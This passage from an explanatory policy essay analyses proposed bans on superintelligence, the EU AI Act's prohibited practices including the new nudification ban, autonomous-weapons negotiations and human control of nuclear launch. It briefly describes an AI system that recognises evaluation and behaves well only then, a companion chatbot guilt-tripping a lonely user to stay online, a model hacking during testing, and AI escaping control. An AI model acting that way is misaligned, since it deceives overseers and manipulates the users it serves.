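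A redraft could separate the two aims. The permanent ban would cover only systems that outperform qualified professionals, without human help, on nearly all the tasks in a published test. A developer whose system showed a precursor trait would have to stop and get the department's approval before continuing. People who already had such a model could keep using it unless officials found it to be dangerous. Only people who knowingly evaded the review could be sent to prison.

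This version would be clearer and would harm ordinary users less, but Schlangen's critics would notice that a system could be disastrous without being good at nearly everything. Exceptional skill at hacking, persuasion and AI research might be enough. The review would therefore matter more than the ban, and it would have to apply before a company finished training the model.

### A narrow zone or a general halt

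A ban on finished superintelligence would be narrow, and it would have almost no drawbacks now because nobody has such a system. However, officials might recognise superintelligence only after a company had built it, when it could already be too dangerous to test. All three texts therefore add restrictions on compute, skills or research so that officials can intervene earlier, but these restrictions affect much more than superintelligence.

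The American pause would stop work on new frontier models at once. ControlAI's draft for Britain uses a narrow definition, but it would make it a crime to do work designed to materially improve any of the four precursor skills, including the ability to break into computer systems independently. A developer trying to make its model better at security engineering might be committing an offence, even if it never intended to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say more directly that they want to halt the advance of general AI before it can automate its own research.

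In practice, then, these proposals would halt frontier general AI in order to prevent superintelligence. They do well on severity and irreversibility, two of the questions for judging a proposed zone, but badly on separability. A halt could still be right, but its supporters have to justify what would be lost by stopping general models, and can't assume that everyone who fears superintelligence has already agreed to it.

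A halt is also easier to enforce against large companies, because officials can check a compute limit more easily than an ability nobody has yet measured. But those companies and their customers would lose far more under a halt.

Support seems to fall as the demands become more specific. Sobel counts more than 125 British parliamentarians in a coalition that backs binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but a little over 70 signed the letter supporting his ban. Some of the others may not have been asked to sign. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government rejects the ban but is exploring narrower measures on national security risks. According to Schlangen, Casar now favours a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress and thinks it might attract some Republicans.

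### Lost benefits, power and rival states

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan, the world would give up useful abilities, the United States would lose its technological lead, companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspections could reveal secrets. They still prefer this to a race to superintelligence.

Whether a halt to superintelligence is justified depends partly on how many lives the AI would have saved, how long the halt lasts, and how much it lowers the chance of extinction. Suppose the AI would have saved a million lives a year through better medicine, and the halt lasts 20 years. Those 20 million lives would be lost. In a world of 8 billion people, the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.25 percentage points to save as many. If the AI would have saved 10 million lives a year and the halt lasted 50 years, it would have to lower the chance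 by 6.25 points. Someone who put the total risk of extinction at 5 percent would then have to oppose the halt. This calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for a halt, and all benefits of the AI besides longer lives, which would weaken it.

A shorter halt would have fewer downsides, and AI might make one possible by helping to solve the safety problem. Scher and colleagues call relying on this "an irresponsible gamble", because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to help. In an Anthropic experiment in April 2026, AI agents greatly outperformed two researchers on one safety problem, which is some evidence that early systems won't be too weak. The experiment provides little evidence about whether they can be trusted, since people had chosen the problem and could score the answers.

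Critics also fear that a ban would concentrate power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse centralised data centres, the monitoring of training and lists of researchers. They reply that without a ban, one to ten people at a private company might control a superintelligence. That is a strong reply if someone can control a superintelligence. If nobody can, as they argue elsewhere, the company's leaders would gain nothing, and government surveillance has to be weighed against catastrophe rather than against private control.

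MIRI's plan would also protect the leading AI companies from new competition, which its supporters should address. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one above 10²⁴ operations, so the few companies that already had leading models would face no new rivals for as long as the halt lasted, possibly decades. Governments might have to regulate those companies' prices or require them to share access.

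Rival states are the hardest problem for a national ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are a reason not to rely on the American bill alone. Sanders and Casar's bill does direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls in the meantime.

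An agreement not to build superintelligence could serve every state's interests if all of them believed it was uncontrollable, because none would want to build it. But a government that thought it could control superintelligence would have a strong reason to cheat. Monitoring would have to be good enough to stop such a government, and Scher and colleagues concede that they can't predict how well it would work. States would also keep their chips, so one that left the agreement could restart quickly. Destroying the chips might delay a restart by a decade or more, but it would do much more harm to everyone who uses AI.

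If a state refuses to stop, Scher and colleagues propose that other states begin with diplomacy and sanctions. Those states could then escalate to "other means", which might include sabotage or military force. Leaders might eventually have to choose between tolerating a secret project and abandoning the agreement to compete with it. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which governments could adopt without first deciding whether superintelligence should ever exist.

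## Bans defined by use: the EU's prohibited practices and autonomous weapons

A ban on superintelligence would take useful models away from people who would never misuse them. Lawmakers can avoid this by keeping the technology legal and banning particular uses. For example, the same face-recognition program can unlock a phone, find a missing child or track everyone at a protest, and a ban on use can forbid the tracking and still allow the other two.

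The best-known bans of this kind are in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as the first law in the world to draw red lines for AI. Eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they cover:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
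- exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm
- social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personality over time, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
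- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer their race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality
- identifying people in public places in real time for the police, with exceptions

Most of these practices couldn't cause a catastrophe. European lawmakers banned them because they saw the practices as violations of dignity, equality and other rights. The case for each ban therefore rests mainly on how little society loses by giving up the practice. Nearly every ban also has conditions or exceptions, which largely determine what it covers.

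### Manipulation

The ban on manipulation applies only if four conditions are met. First, someone supplies or uses an AI system. Second, the system uses subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too fast to notice, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Third, the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Fourth, the resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

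Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), manipulation can be prohibited even if nobody intended it. A model may learn manipulative techniques from examples in its training data, or because the people who train it give it better ratings when it uses them. The Commission also suggests borrowing from consumer law, under which officials only need to show that a practice is likely to change an average person's decision.

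One of the Commission's examples of deception is an AI system that recognises when someone is evaluating it, behaves well during the evaluation and then resumes its bad behaviour. The ban may cover such a system if it is likely to cause significant harm. The ban usually wouldn't cover a chatbot that invents a fact by accident if the developer has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the chatbot out of sensitive areas such as health. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that personalised advertising isn't inherently manipulative.

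Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely user that it will be hurt if he logs off, and he stays up talking to it most nights. The message is probably manipulative, and without it he might have gone to bed. The ban applies only if his lost sleep, or a depression that follows, counts as significant harm and the chatbot plausibly caused it. Regulators could reasonably disagree about that, so although this provision is in a list of prohibitions, it works more like a general goal than a prescriptive rule.

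The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the prohibitions mean. The Commission recommends interpreting the prohibitions narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines. Borderline cases like the companion chatbot may therefore remain legal.

### Face recognition by the police

The ban on police use of remote biometric identification is much more exact. This technology recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The police may not do this in real time in places open to the public. A short delay still counts as real time, so they can't avoid the ban by waiting a minute before running the search. The Act allows searches of older footage but treats them as high-risk.

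There are three exceptions. The police may search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. They may act to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the country must have passed a law that permits the practice. The police have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete everything if the request is rejected. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and they can't rely on its output alone for a decision that has an adverse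 legal effect on someone.

In practice, then, the ban works like a licensing system in which judges decide on each search. A camera used to find one kidnapper still has to scan everyone who walks past, so their privacy depends on how strictly judges examine the requests.

This ban also covers only use, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points out in *Prohibited practices*. A company can legally sell the equipment, and an intelligence agency can use it for national security, which the Act exempts. The European Commission says that a system sold for both policing and national security must still comply with the Act.

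### Fines and enforcement

A company that violates Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe €7 billion, while an app developer with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000. The lower limit is sensible for an honest start-up that misreads the law, but it may not deter a small firm whose whole business is the forbidden practice.

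National authorities enforce most of the prohibitions, on their own initiative or after a complaint. Governments had until 2 August 2025, six months after the bans began to apply, to appoint them. The preamble to the 2026 amendments, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, acknowledges delays in setting up national governance of the Act.

There is little public record of enforcement. Jarovsky lists the maximum fines as of December 2026 but gives no example of a regulator imposing one. The bans may still have worked, since companies could have dropped forbidden products without being fined. But with so few known cases, there is little evidence of how regulators will interpret phrases such as "significant harm".

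Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office now supervises, with some exceptions, AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models and AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. This should make enforcement against the biggest companies more consistent, since they will deal mainly with one office instead of authorities in 27 countries.

### The ban on nudification apps

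Two more prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). One covers AI that makes realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and the other covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 included neither ban. National governments added one in March 2026, and the European Parliament adopted an equivalent at the same time, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A few months earlier, users of the social network X had used its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress large numbers of women, and some children, in photographs. The preamble to the amendments refers more generally to the widespread use of such tools.

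In comments to the Council of the EU, Finland objected to adding new prohibitions through this law, arguing that they would delay the other amendments and give companies too little notice. Ireland supported a ban, and the Irish MEP Michael McNamara led the effort in Parliament, as Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* reports.

For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such material, including some whose names appeared only in leftover search results. Of the 50, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were still online. Another 22 members had their biography or portrait displayed beside a link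 to an undressing tool.

The ban covers a supplier if making such material is the system's intended purpose. It also covers a supplier who lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that doesn't require significant technical changes to the system. A user violates the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making the material.

The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, pictures of people nobody could identify, medical images or simple retouching that reveals nothing new. The table shows how the rules apply to the companies that might be responsible.

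| Situation | Does the ban cover the company? |
|---|---|
| It sells an app for undressing people in photographs without their consent | Yes |
| It offers a general image generator that does this on request and has no adequate safeguards | Yes |
| It offers a generator with strong filters, which a user once got around | Probably not, if it corrects the problem |
| It has trained an image model but hasn't supplied it to anyone | No |
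| It released an open-weight model that makes such images only after substantial retraining | Probably not, but the ban covers anyone who retrains the model and supplies it for this purpose |

The ban can therefore apply to the maker of a model as well as the maker of an app, but only once the model's maker supplies a working system. The preamble states that the ban shouldn't stop developers from building the underlying technical capability. It also states that which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how a developer releases a system, so regulators may expect less of a developer that has published its model's weights.

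The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The guidelines would be most useful if they clarified how much retraining counts as a "significant technical modification", since that determines how far makers of open-weight models are responsible.

Society loses almost nothing from this ban, but enforcing it will be hard. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them outside Europe, whose owners may ignore a fine. They want the EU to make app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars check whom they serve. These businesses are easier to find than the sites' owners, and an undressing app that can't take payments or appear in a store loses most of its customers.

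### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Whether an army may let a machine choose whom to kill is therefore a matter for national policy and international law.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. A US Defense Department directive covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition and emphasises that the person who activates such a weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

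China suggested a far narrower definition in 2018. To meet it, a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect.

A naval gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles is autonomous under the American and ICRC definitions, though few people want to ban it. A drone that searched a city for people matching a profile wouldn't be autonomous under China's definition, as long as somebody could call it back. A ban based on a broad definition needs many exceptions, while one based on China's would forbid only weapons that hardly any army wants.

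### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Many supporters of a treaty try to solve this problem with two tiers of rules. Under the ICRC's 2021 proposal, states would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. They would regulate the others by limiting their targets, how long and over how large an area they operate, and their use near civilians. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. The naval gun would probably remain legal, because it attacks missiles over open sea while its crew watches.

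Other governments would make the first tier much narrower, banning only weapons that nobody could use without breaking the laws of war. The two versions differ most over a drone that reliably recognises enemy soldiers. The ICRC would ban it because it targets people, while the narrower version would allow it under human supervision.

The United States has long argued that existing law is enough because it already bans all indiscriminate weapons. This is a fair criticism of the narrower version, whose first tier would mostly repeat that rule, but a weaker one of the ICRC's version, which would forbid weapons that current law may permit. Supporters of autonomous weapons say these weapons could react faster than people, keep working when an enemy jams their communications, and perhaps harm fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. Opponents reply that a machine can't weigh the value of a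 life or answer for a mistake, and that cheap autonomous weapons would make it easier to kill on a large scale.

### The November conference

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the treaty and consider a text that could have become the basis for new rules, as Travers (2026) explained beforehand in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*. Halfway through the meeting, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaigners' count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

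The conference works by consensus, so one state can stop a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. They could still adopt it as a binding protocol at a later meeting, but any member could block that too. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the failure to agree on a treaty mandate to opposition from both Russia and the United States.

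The convention's members have banned a new weapon before. In 1995 they prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The ban covered only lasers designed for that purpose, so armies could keep the ones they use to measure distances and guide bombs. Armies gave up little by accepting it, and would give up far more by renouncing autonomous weapons, which are already becoming useful in war.

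Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as other groups of states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They wouldn't need Russian or American consent to do so, but the treaty couldn't bind either country without it. The United States, Russia and China never joined those two treaties. Since 2025, five European countries that border Russia have also left the landmine treaty because they feared an attack. A treaty among 98 willing states might still make autonomous weapons less acceptable and harder to sell, but it would least affect the armies most likely to use them.

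### Human control over nuclear launch

In a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, the United Kingdom and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then.

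These are political statements, so no court can enforce them and a later leader can abandon them. The US Congress also wrote a statement of policy into its defence act in December 2024. Under that policy, the military's use of AI shouldn't weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires deliberate human action. This is domestic law, so Congress can change it.

The pledges also differ in what they cover. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. A president could make that decision personally while relying on an AI system's false warning of an attack, with only minutes to check it. The joint paper is better on this point because it also covers "informing" a decision, which includes giving such a warning. None of the pledges allows other countries to inspect how a government uses AI in its command systems.

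Leaders have their own reason to keep this promise, since none of them wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Even without inspectors, it is probably more reliable than a promise to give up autonomous drones.

### Dangers a use ban can and can't prevent

Bans on use work best when an identifiable organisation would have to do the forbidden thing repeatedly and fairly openly. An employer that tracks its workers' emotions has to buy software, install it and monitor people who can complain. A regulator can demand the records, stop the practice and fine the employer, while everyone else keeps using the technology.

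An army is much harder to check. The conventional weapons treaty has no inspectors, and inspectors might find little anyway, because whether a drone needs a person's approval before it fires may depend on a software setting that soldiers can change in minutes. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans by purpose, but its inspectors can examine factories and stocks. The EU's rules, which usually address more limited harms, therefore have the strongest enforcement, while limits on the gravest uses of AI depend largely on governments' restraint.

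Some dangers arise before anyone puts a system to use. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, apart from deliberate tests in real-world conditions. Article 5 wouldn't have covered the break-in at Hugging Face even if OpenAI had been testing its models in Europe, because OpenAI had no forbidden purpose and hacking isn't among the practices the article bans.

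The same gap exists for a general model that could help someone make a pathogen, or one that could automate AI research. Neither has a forbidden purpose, so in the EU only the broader duties for general-purpose models apply. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime in many countries, and a new ban on using AI for it would hardly deter someone willing to commit mass murder. A ban on use also can't deal with an AI system that escapes human control.

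The nudification ban offers a partial solution, because it also covers suppliers who meant no harm but failed to prevent a foreseeable misuse. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for models that help with biological weapons. However, "reasonable and adequate" safeguards can still fail. When an image filter fails, the company can repair it and the police can pursue the offender, although the victim has already suffered. Neither step would stop an epidemic, so a rule of this kind couldn't replace controls on hazardous data and DNA orders.
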